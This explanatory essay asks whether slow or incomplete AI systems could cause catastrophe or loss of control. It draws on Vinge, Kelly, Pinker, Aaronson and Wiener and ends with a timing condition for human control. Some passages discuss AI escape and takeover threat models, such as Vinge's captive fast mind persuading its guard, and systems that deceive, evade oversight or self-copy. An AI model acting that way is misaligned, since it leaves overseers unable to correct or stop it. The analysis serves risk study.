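# Can a slow or incomplete machine mind be dangerous? Speed of thought, partial intelligence and catastrophic harm

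## What "slow" and "partial" mean for a thinking machine

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have long disagreed about how complete and how fast a machine mind must be to do great harm. Some argue that slow hardware, slow experiments and missing abilities keep machines from becoming a serious threat. Others argue that a machine well short of a full human mind can still do great damage, because it may be very quick at one narrow task, run in many copies, or receive help and authority from people. The idea of a slow machine mind is older than today's AI systems. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) allowed that someone might build a human-level machine on hardware weaker than a brain if they accepted its being "literally slow", though he thought this far-fetched.

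Suppose a program reasons as well as a competent professional but takes a month to do what the professional does in a day. It also remembers nothing from one job to the next, so it repeats its mistakes. Could it cause many deaths, or become impossible to switch off? The answer depends on which of several meanings we give to "slow", "incomplete" and "dangerous", though most people would probably say no.

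### Four meanings of speed

Computer makers rate a machine by how many elementary calculations, or operations, its processors can do per second. This is a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks, because that also depends on what the operations are used for. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. The University of Electro-Communications announced in *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) that a Japanese and American team had used Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections (synapses) between them. GeekWire reported that one second of mouse activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The operations went into modelling each neuron in detail, as hundreds of separate compartments.

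An older simulation was even slower. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (RIKEN, 2013) describes a run in which 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1% the size of the brain's, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. Nobody claims that these simulations think. They show only that a machine can perform an enormous number of operations and still run slower than real time.

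The operation count can also mislead because a computer may run far below its rated speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, and sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second. That is about 1% of its processors' combined peak of roughly 2,200 quadrillion. Simulated neurons exchange very small messages at irregular times, and the computer spends much of its time moving scattered data.

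When people call a mind quick or slow, they usually mean its serial speed, which is how quickly one copy of a system gets through steps that must come one after another. A machine is slow at a mental task if its serial speed is lower than that of a person doing the same task. A program that takes a month to do a professional's day of work has about one thirtieth of the professional's serial speed.

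Throughput is the work that all running copies do together in a given time. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the slow program on separate jobs that would each take a person a day, they finish about as many jobs per day as 33 people would. But if the company gives them a single job of ten steps, each of which would take a person a day and needs the result of the step before, the program takes 300 days instead of a person's ten, and 999 of the copies go unused.

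Companies that run language models face a trade-off between serial speed (how fast each answer is produced) and total output. A language model writes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word, and normally produces each token based on the ones before it. The company can serve a few customers at once quickly, or many at once more slowly and more cheaply. In a made-up example, ten customers who each get 100 tokens a second receive 1,000 tokens a second in total, while a hundred customers who each get 30 receive 3,000. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how cost per token rises with serial speed for several popular models.

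Most jobs are partly serial, and Amdahl's law, which *Parallel algorithms in linear algebra* (2010) explains, puts a limit on how much extra processors can help. Let *f* be the share of a job that extra processors cannot speed up, and *P* the number of processors. The speed-up over one processor is then at most

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*P*).

If *f* is one tenth, meaning a tenth of the work is serial, a thousand processors make the job about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. The same limit applies to copies of the slow program, which would need at least three days to finish a job that takes one copy 30 days. In practice the limit is often higher, because people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, and in many of those the serial share is smaller.

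No one yet knows how much of thinking is serial in this sense. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that some problems, including making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions, contain chains of steps that no parallel method can shorten without losing correctness. The conjecture concerns the worst cases, and the paper acknowledges that a parallel method might solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or come close enough to be useful. Many slow copies working in parallel therefore have a handicap, but its size depends on the task.

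Another measure is time to finish, which runs from the start of a real task to its end and includes waiting for outside events. Long waits remove most of a fast mind's lead and most of a slow mind's lag. Suppose an experiment needs one hour of thought and then 48 hours for cells to grow in a dish. A person finishes in 49 hours. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster finishes in just over 48 hours, a saving of 2%. The slow program, which thinks thirty times slower than the person, needs 30 hours for the thinking and finishes in 78 hours, about 1.6 times as long as the person takes.

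### Three ways of being partial

We need some idea of a whole mind before we can call one partial. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the breadth of human ability. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and scores ten abilities separately, each worth ten points. These include mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and the ability to store new long-term memories. A machine that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100.

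Very different machines can earn the same total below 100. A machine that earns five of ten points on every ability scores 50, and so does one that earns full marks on half the abilities and nothing on the rest. The first machine is partial in that it cannot do much of what an adult can, and a competent person is better than it at everything it does.

The uneven machine is harder to classify, and it is the kind that AI companies have actually built. Researchers call its profile "jagged". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning, and zero for storing new memories. Newer models have since overtaken it, but its scores show how uneven one system's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the missing memory to amnesia, and warn that even a system with a total of 90 would be badly impaired if it had this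 gap. They note that developers work around it, for instance by giving the model a very long record of what has happened so far, but they think this fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The effect of a gap therefore depends partly on what people build around the machine.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems in that 2025 study do not qualify as AGI, because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. A machine that cannot form memories fails this test however well it writes code. The failure tells us not to call the machine AGI, but it is no evidence that the code is harmless.

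A system can also have an ability but perform unreliably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, and measured their reliability separately from their average success. One measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)² for a task the agent completes in a fraction *p* of repeated attempts, averaged across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to hand over only if the agent is consistent. Across 15 models, the researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They left the severity of failures out of their overall score because,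 they argued, an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

How much unreliability limits a machine depends on whether anyone can notice and undo its mistakes. If a machine succeeds once in ten attempts, and someone can quickly tell which attempt worked, it needs ten attempts on average, so its unreliability makes it slower. But if a task has 100 steps and none can be retried, a machine that is 99% reliable at each step has only a 37% chance of completing it.

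A partial mind, then, has some human mental abilities, perhaps to a superhuman degree, and lacks others or is unreliable in them.

### The four cases

Putting speed and completeness together gives four cases.

| | Whole mind | Partial mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | All the abilities of a capable adult, at more than human serial speed | Superhuman speed at some tasks, with gaps or unreliable abilities elsewhere |
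| **Slow** | All the abilities of a capable adult, at less than human serial speed | Less than human serial speed, and gaps or unreliable abilities as well |

Vinge imagined a machine that is fast and whole, a human-level mind held captive by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that it would find a way out. He distinguished this mind, which is merely faster than a human one, from a better mind. His machine on weak hardware is slow and whole. Language models are mostly fast and partial, but the label applies to a system at a particular task, since the same program can be fast with text and slow with a mouse. GPT-5 scored points for speed in reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none on seven other speed tests, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

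The forgetful program that takes a month to do a day's work is both slow and partial. So is any current kind of brain simulation that runs slower than real time, if it could think at all. The mouse model has no plasticity, the rewiring by which brains learn. Feng and colleagues also left it out of their human-scale model, because biologists do not yet know enough to set its values across a whole brain.

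A slow and partial machine is the hardest of the four to call a threat. People have time to watch what it does, and it may be unable to learn the abilities it lacks, even given time. If it is dangerous, that is largely because of how many copies are running or what people do for it and allow it to do, rather than what a single copy can do alone.

### Harms, and the routes to them

Serious damage means deaths, injuries or large losses that stay within one place or organisation and that the rest of society can absorb. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of essential systems, such as power or food supply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, uses a similar threshold for "severe harm", meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity.

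Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is separate from that scale. It need not hurt anybody at first, and a catastrophe can happen without it, since a machine can do terrible things for an owner who could switch it off at any moment. Published definitions set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A program that took technicians a weekend to remove might meet the European definition but would hardly meet the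 stricter one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter definition for emergency planning, and notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

A machine can cause harm through misuse, by accident, or by pursuing its own aims. Shah and colleagues divide the risks in much the same way. Their example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Their example of an accident is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They use "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, in a deliberately broad sense of "knowingly". They also include structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at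 fault.

These routes differ greatly in how much ability they require. For misuse, a machine may need only the one skill its user lacks, because the user supplies the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues say that systems such as "pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on infrastructure, might arrive before or after AGI. An accident requires hardly any ability, but it does require delegated authority, the power to act that people or institutions give a machine, whatever its abilities.

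A system that pursues its own aims against human resistance needs the most ability. Bengio and colleagues list deception, planning, evading oversight and self-copying among the relevant abilities, but report that experts don't agree on which combination is necessary or at what level. The system would also need a tendency to use these abilities harmfully and a setting that let it do so.

Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from accidents significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on machine mistakes. This is reasonable to the extent that people apply the engineering. One precaution they name is keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Someone has to decide not to give a system that authority, and keep to the decision,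 however limited the system is.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals match ours would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Their estimate of the danger doesn't transfer to a partial machine because it concerns AGI, but misalignment and misuse are independent routes to harm for a partial machine too.

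The forgetful program's limits matter differently on each route. A patient criminal might wait a month for a plan he could not have made himself. Nobody would let the program run a power station, which needs decisions in seconds, but an institution might well let it rule on pensions or permits, where a month's wait is normal and a repeated mistake could do serious damage. To pursue an aim of its own for a year, the program would need some record of what it had done the week before, and being able to write notes and reread them would give it the beginnings of one.

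## Arguments that speed of thought gives little power

Several writers argue that thinking fast gives a mind little power by itself, because speed does not supply abilities the mind lacks and the rest of the world does not speed up with it. They therefore deny that a very fast machine should be easy to fear if one as slow as the forgetful program is hard to fear. If they are right, slowness also takes little power away from a mind, though they rarely discuss this.

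### Fast minds and fast dogs

Writers who think speed matters a great deal usually imagine a human mind running faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". He pictured such a mind held captive and thinking a million times faster than its masters, so that it would get through a year of thought in 32 seconds of their time. He expected it to "burn out" within a few weeks of their time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the mind.

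The captive has only limited contact with the outside, however, and an escape plan that depends on people can go no faster than they do. Suppose the captive must exchange a hundred messages with a guard who takes a minute over each reply. However fast the captive thinks, the exchange takes 100 minutes, or about 190 years of its own time. It can choose every word carefully, and that may well be enough, but the guard still has 100 minutes to become suspicious.

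Vinge expected machine minds to be fast from the beginning. He thought the software would take so many false starts that hardware would be far more powerful than a brain before anyone succeeded.

Vernor Vinge did not think weak superhumanity, meaning a mind that is only quicker than a human one, was a good guide to what was coming. He contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", meaning a mind that is better as well as quicker. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used the dog to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that people owe their intelligence partly to years of experience and training, which faster hardware may not replace. Walsh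 still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, though perhaps only through painful programming by people.

Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that nobody has tested whether a dog that thought faster could play chess. Some people have near-normal abilities with most of their brain missing, which suggests to him that brain tissue is more general-purpose than it looks, but this is weak evidence that a faster dog could play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the better answer that a computer emulating a human brain would start with human abilities, so the dog is the wrong comparison.

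The dog argument does show that time cannot make up for a missing ability, whether the machine is slow or fast. The forgetful program would still be repeating its mistakes after a century.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom thought each kind was suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things.

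*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the fall seems to the mind to last several hours. (A one-metre fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.) The friend still speaks and moves at human speed, so the mind has to wait whenever it needs something from him. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

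His scheme leaves out a mind that is slower than ours but more intelligent, except perhaps as a member of a collective. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, define a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast" as a typical human mind but much more intelligent. A slower mind of that intelligence would still be formidable at any task where an answer next month is as useful as one today.

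In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds inside a computer, watched by ordinary people outside. As the computer gets faster, the outsiders can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind until they understand nothing. Hutter regards this as interesting for the outsiders if the society only computes more efficiently with a fixed amount of matter. He sees a threat to them if it turns more and more matter into computers, because it then competes with them for resources. On this account, speed makes the minds incomprehensible, but they become dangerous by expanding in the physical world, which requires factories and robots.

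### Thinking in real time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, has made two arguments about time. The less familiar one appears in a 2017 essay on what he calls the myth of a superhuman AI. People who believe machines can have minds often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies, roughly, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that another can. They reason that if thinking is a procedure, a computer can do it as well as a brain can.

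Kelly objects that this equivalence holds only if the computer has unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, and the time a computation takes can be a matter of life and death. He concludes that two systems built on very different platforms will not be equivalent in real time. In his view, equivalent thinking requires equivalent material, so a very human-like mind would need something like human tissue.

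His premise is correct. For example, a mouse that thought as slowly as the mouse simulation on Fugaku runs would react too late to escape most cats.

It doesn't follow that a machine must be slow at the tasks that brains perform. A calculator would be very slow at long division if it had to simulate the neurons of a person doing it, but it divides directly. Kelly gives similar examples himself, noting that search engines already remember far more than people can, and that aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping. If different materials favour different ways of thinking, a silicon mind that works well will probably think differently from us. Kelly agrees, and regards this difference as the main asset of AI. But that is no reason to expect such a mind to be slower than ours, and at some tasks it will be much faster.

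Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, gives one reason for this in *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier essay by Kelly. A neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, so anything a brain does within a second must take about a hundred successive steps or fewer, with vast numbers of neurons working at once. A processor takes billions of steps in that second. It can use long step-by-step procedures that no brain could finish in time, so its speed may affect which methods it can use as well as how soon it finishes.

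Kelly's claim about equivalent materials is also too strong, because a machine only has to be fast enough for the task and does not have to match a brain's timing exactly. Yampolskiy gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could have done so if it had run faster. A faster chip made of the same material would have been enough.

The argument is right that a slow mind may be useless when a deadline is short, as in driving or surgery. But if a machine takes a month to find a flaw in a bank's software, the discovery is still useful unless someone has repaired the flaw by then. Whether anyone would pay to run such a slow machine is a separate question.

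### Waiting for experiments

Kelly made his better-known argument, which is about waiting, in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, and repeated most of it in 2017. He was attacking a scenario in which a newly created AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then orders custom proteins from online laboratories. A courier delivers them two days later, and they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build better devices.

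Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything published so far and thinking hard about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Researchers have to run experiments, and those on living cells take days, months or years. He claimed that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider.

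Simulation helps less than one might hope. Kelly pointed out in 2017 that a computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell only if it leaves something out. Researchers must then test against real cells whether the omission matters. Kelly objected to the idea that AI would lead to discoveries within hours or days, though he did not deny that it would speed up science.

Amdahl's law applies to faster thinking as well as to extra processors, and puts numbers on this. Let *p* be the share of a project that consists of thinking, and *s* the factor by which a machine speeds up the thinking. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

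1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has *s* = 1,000. The forgetful program, which thinks thirty times slower than a person, has *s* = 1/30.

| Share of the work that is thinking | With thinking 1,000 times faster, the project goes | With thinking 30 times slower, the project takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 3.9 times as long |
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 15.5 times as long |
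| 90% | 9.9 times faster | 27 times as long |
| 99% | 91 times faster | 30 times as long |

Kelly gives no figure for *p*, but he says that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking is 10% of the work, even an infinitely fast thinker would speed science up by only about 11%. In the same case, the slow program would take about four times as long as a person to finish a project (last column), although its thinking takes thirty times as long. A machine that thinks only three times slower than a person would take just 20% longer. Kelly's argument that fast thinking adds little power therefore also weakens the case that slow machines are harmless.

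Kelly's critics accept that experiments take time, but deny that the time is fixed. Anissimov first questions whether new data are always necessary. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, he argues, but nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. He also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which suggests that a mind well suited to a problem can manage with little information.

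These cases show that people sometimes overlook a discovery for centuries, but not how many such discoveries remain or whether any would matter much. It is also easy in hindsight to pick out the few materials that turned out to be sufficient. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 30 bronze gears from around 100 BC, had no equal for some 1,400 years. Anissimov himself concedes that this may reflect a society too small or unstable to produce such things, as well as a lack of ingenuity.

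He also proposes changing the experiments. Researchers could run them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose the most informative ones first. Drug-testing machines already do some of this, and one he describes tests 1,536 compounds at once. He cites the Second World War, when he thinks innovation was three or four times faster than in the years before, though he admits that the figure is subjective. It is probably also too high, since engineers had working radar and jet engines before the war began.

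Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it. They take up the same objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede Amdahl's law, using the example of a three-hour shopping trip on horseback that includes two hours of travel. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only two and a half times faster.

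Shopping is a misleading comparison, in their view, because a thinker can use thought in place of experiments. It can look harder at existing data, or replace one slow test with many quick but less reliable ones. It can also prepare for several possible results and skip the test. They say engineers did this with early navigation satellites, which had one clock setting with a correction for relativity and another without it.

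A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that better planning shortens the experimental part of a project by a factor *e*. The total speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at one half and thinking a thousand times faster, the project went about twice as fast. If planning also cuts the experiments to a fifth of their length, it goes about ten times as fast. Even if that planning takes a hundred times as much thought, the project goes nearly seven times as fast, because the thinking is done so quickly. A slow machine might also design better experiments, but the extra thinking would take more time than the shorter experiments saved.

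How large *e* can be depends on the field. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years. Researchers removed a bottleneck by improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still took thirteen years. Anissimov suggests chemical systems that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but researchers would still have to run tests on cells to find out whether these systems behave enough like cells. To learn whether a treatment lets patients live five years longer, doctors have to follow some patients for five years.

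### Einstein at a thousand times his speed

The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that no one could say what a general or superhuman intelligence would be. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) offered an example that he thought anyone would recognise: a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. It could propose experiments to human physicists, but would have to wait a very long time, by its own clock, for the results.

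Pinker repeated Kelly's point that data arrive at a rate set by the world, and added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a scientist had to search through them, working a thousand times faster would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to find the right one. He argued that progress depends on the quality of thought needed to look in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be.

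Suppose that building a theory takes a series of choices, with ten options at each step. There are 10 theories with one step, 100 with two, and 10 to the power *d* with *d* steps. In a year, a mind that can check a million theories gets through all those with six steps, while a mind a thousand times faster checks a billion, which covers all those with nine. The speed-up adds only three steps, and if the true theory has twenty, neither mind will find it.

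Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson had started with a machine as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, then imagined it running faster. He sped up a known mind instead of imagining a better one so that nobody could say he had assumed something impossible.

Suppose, in the same example, that good judgment rules out eight of the ten options at every step and leaves two. The slower mind can now search about twenty levels in a year, because two to the twentieth power is just over a million, and the faster mind can search about thirty. Judgment takes the slower mind from six levels to twenty, while speed alone takes it only to nine, which supports Pinker's view that quality matters more. But speed adds ten levels to the search of a mind with good judgment, such as Einstein's, and only three to a blind search.

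Pinker's arithmetic also applies to slow machines. In a blind search, a machine thirty times slower than a person gets only about one and a half levels less deep in the same time when there are ten options at each step, and about five levels less deep when there are two. If a thousandfold gain in speed hardly helps such a search, then slowing it thirtyfold does little harm.

A mind's judgment can also lead it to reject the right option, and thinking faster then takes it further in the wrong direction. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection in a comment on Aaronson's post. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution but could think a thousand times faster. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs, although such a man might have had as high an IQ as Einstein. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more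 a faster Einstein would have produced after about 1917.

Einstein's life provides some evidence on this. He lived to be 76, but *Einstein-Years*, a post by the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, points out that he spent his last decades on a unified theory and made no useful progress. The post attributes this more to the limits of one person's background and interests than to age. It adds that the objection does little to weaken Aaronson's larger point, because a machine could simulate a whole population of scientists and add new ones over the years. Many physicists working over a century did produce the theories that Einstein could not have found alone. So variety may be worth more than additional speed, and a group of slow minds can have variety too.

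Mateus Araújo, another commenter, estimated that a faster-thinking Einstein might have published special relativity up to 43 years earlier, because the theory needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862. If that is right, a good enough mind could have learned something new and important about physics without new apparatus, contrary to Kelly's remark about colliders. But this is one case, chosen because it worked, and relativity depended unusually little on new experiments. Cell biology offers fewer chances to make discoveries without them.

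In a second round of the debate, published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about whether the word "superintelligence" describes anything real. Pinker compared it to the "superpowers" of comic books. Some machines fly and others see X-rays, he wrote, but each uses its own technology, not a general "superpower". Aaronson answered that nothing in physics seems to rule out a mind far better than ours, since the human brain was limited by the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget, and these limits do not apply to machines. Pinker may be right that there will only ever be separate machines, each excellent at particular things. Those machines would be partial minds, and whether they were dangerous would depend on what they were excellent at.

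### Discovery and harm

Nearly all of Kelly's examples are things nobody yet knows how to do, such as curing cancer, stopping ageing and building a working fusion reactor. But much harm requires no discovery. Criminals don't need a new theory to imitate someone's voice, or to attack a hospital through a software flaw that has been public for a year. A person planning mass murder might use a disease that biologists described long ago.

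An attacker can also skip much of the testing that makes medicine slow. Doctors need years to find out whether a drug helps most patients and injures very few, and a poison doesn't have to meet that standard. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest against scenarios in which unknown science has to work at the first attempt, like the one with the courier and the self-assembling proteins, and much weaker where the science is already known.

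Known methods still take time to carry out. People have to obtain equipment and learn practical skills, and cultures grow at the same rate however clever their owner is. Suppose a physical attack takes a person 200 days, of which 10 are planning and 190 are preparation that no amount of thought can shorten. A machine that plans a thousand times faster, and relies on the same helpers, needs just over 190 days. The police have almost as long to notice something, which limits what speed can do. But a machine that takes three times as long as the person to plan needs only 220 days.

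Attacks on computers involve much less waiting, since an attacker can often test an idea in seconds. Yudkowsky and Soares use software as their example of a field where people experiment constantly because it is cheap. They contrast it with space probes, where a mistake is so expensive that engineers do as much thinking as possible beforehand. When attacking computers, a fast machine gets nearly the full benefit of its speed and may finish before anyone can intervene, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared long ago. A slow machine is held back by nearly the full extent of its slowness, and the owners might well have repaired the flaw before the forgetful program could use it.

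The sceptics still see some risk in AI. Kelly thinks a superhuman AI is very unlikely but not impossible, and he supports work on making AI friendly, much as he supports watching for asteroids. Pinker expects trouble from systems designed to replace workers, to sort people or to fool them. He compares these hazards to falls, fires and drownings, each of which needs its own precautions. Walsh argues that runaway machine intelligence may never arrive, but warns that even quite limited AI is likely to change the nature of war.

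## Arguments that a limited machine can still do great harm

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early case for fearing limited machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can do damage without exceeding human intelligence, because it may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. He first presented the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May.

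### The car and the bottle factory

Wiener accepted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we build, but he saw no guarantee that we will understand it in less time than the machine takes to act, or even within a generation. He was responding to a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred from this that a machine's makers can always step in and change its course.

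When Wiener wrote, machines already did a limited range of things far faster and more precisely than people. He argued that a machine can outperform people within that range without being more intelligent than they are. If people take longer to understand the machine than it takes to finish, their criticism comes too late. He concluded that human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

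His example was a car, which needs no intelligence to hit a wall before the driver can see it, react and brake. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 28 metres before braking.

An off switch is also useless if the machine's owner lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the patient's muscles are sound but he falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

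In Wiener's other example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. It makes an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The story doesn't need a fast machine, although Wiener offered it as a case of one that works too quickly for people to follow. The factory could make bottles at the ordinary rate, and the owner, who could stop the line on any day, would still fail to do so because he learns too late that the bottles won't sell. Wiener remarked later in the lecture that such trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

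The machines Wiener described had only partial intelligence. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, IBM's checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, but they were clumsy at finishing off a winning game because they used the same strategy throughout. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought for a long time. He still thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day direct a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, since getting enough experience from real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

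### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known of those checkers programs, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

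Samuel may have been right that machines have no will, but the bottle factory can be dangerous without one. Its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. Wiener had made this point in 1949, in an article for the *New York Times* that never appeared. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his prediction that machines would do what we ask of them instead of what we ought to ask. The danger is that people can discover too late what their instructions implied, even if a person gave every instruction.

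Samuel's reply works better against another part of the lecture. In it, Wiener compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, which suggests a machine with purposes of its own.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the new field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind nearly two decades later. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. He also observed that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he thought them much cruder than the brain, and that the gap had since narrowed a great deal. Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence for Samuel's view, but it is weaker evidence about later machines, which people have given more power to act without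 human approval.

### A condition for control

Wiener's argument can be turned into a condition. The control loop is the sequence by which people notice what a machine is doing, decide what to do about it and act. People keep control only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm,

where both sides of the comparison start when the machine begins to do the harmful thing. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses a similar model, based on the distance a car needs to stop. Part of that distance is the driver's reaction and part is the braking, so even perfect brakes may not be enough. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee control, because the people who notice must also have the power and the will to act, and what they do has to work.

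Suppose a program controls the pressure in a gas pipeline. Because of a faulty sensor, it keeps raising the pressure, and the pipe will burst after 40 seconds. An alarm sounds after 15 seconds, the operator takes 30 seconds to work out which valve to close, and the valve takes 20 seconds to shut. The valve is therefore closed after 65 seconds, 25 seconds after the pipe bursts.

Suppose the forgetful program, which takes a month to do a day's work, advises a city on its drinking water. It recommends a cheaper treatment that slowly corrodes old pipes and releases lead. Assume the damage to children's health becomes permanent after 18 months. The city tests children's blood every two years, so it may take 24 months to notice the problem. Officials then argue about the cause for three months and need another six to make the water safe.

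| Case | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Irreversible harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, human operator | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 65 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Pipeline, automatic relief valve | 1 second | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Water, blood tests every two years | 24 months | 3 months | 6 months | 33 months | 18 months |
| Water, blood tests every three months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

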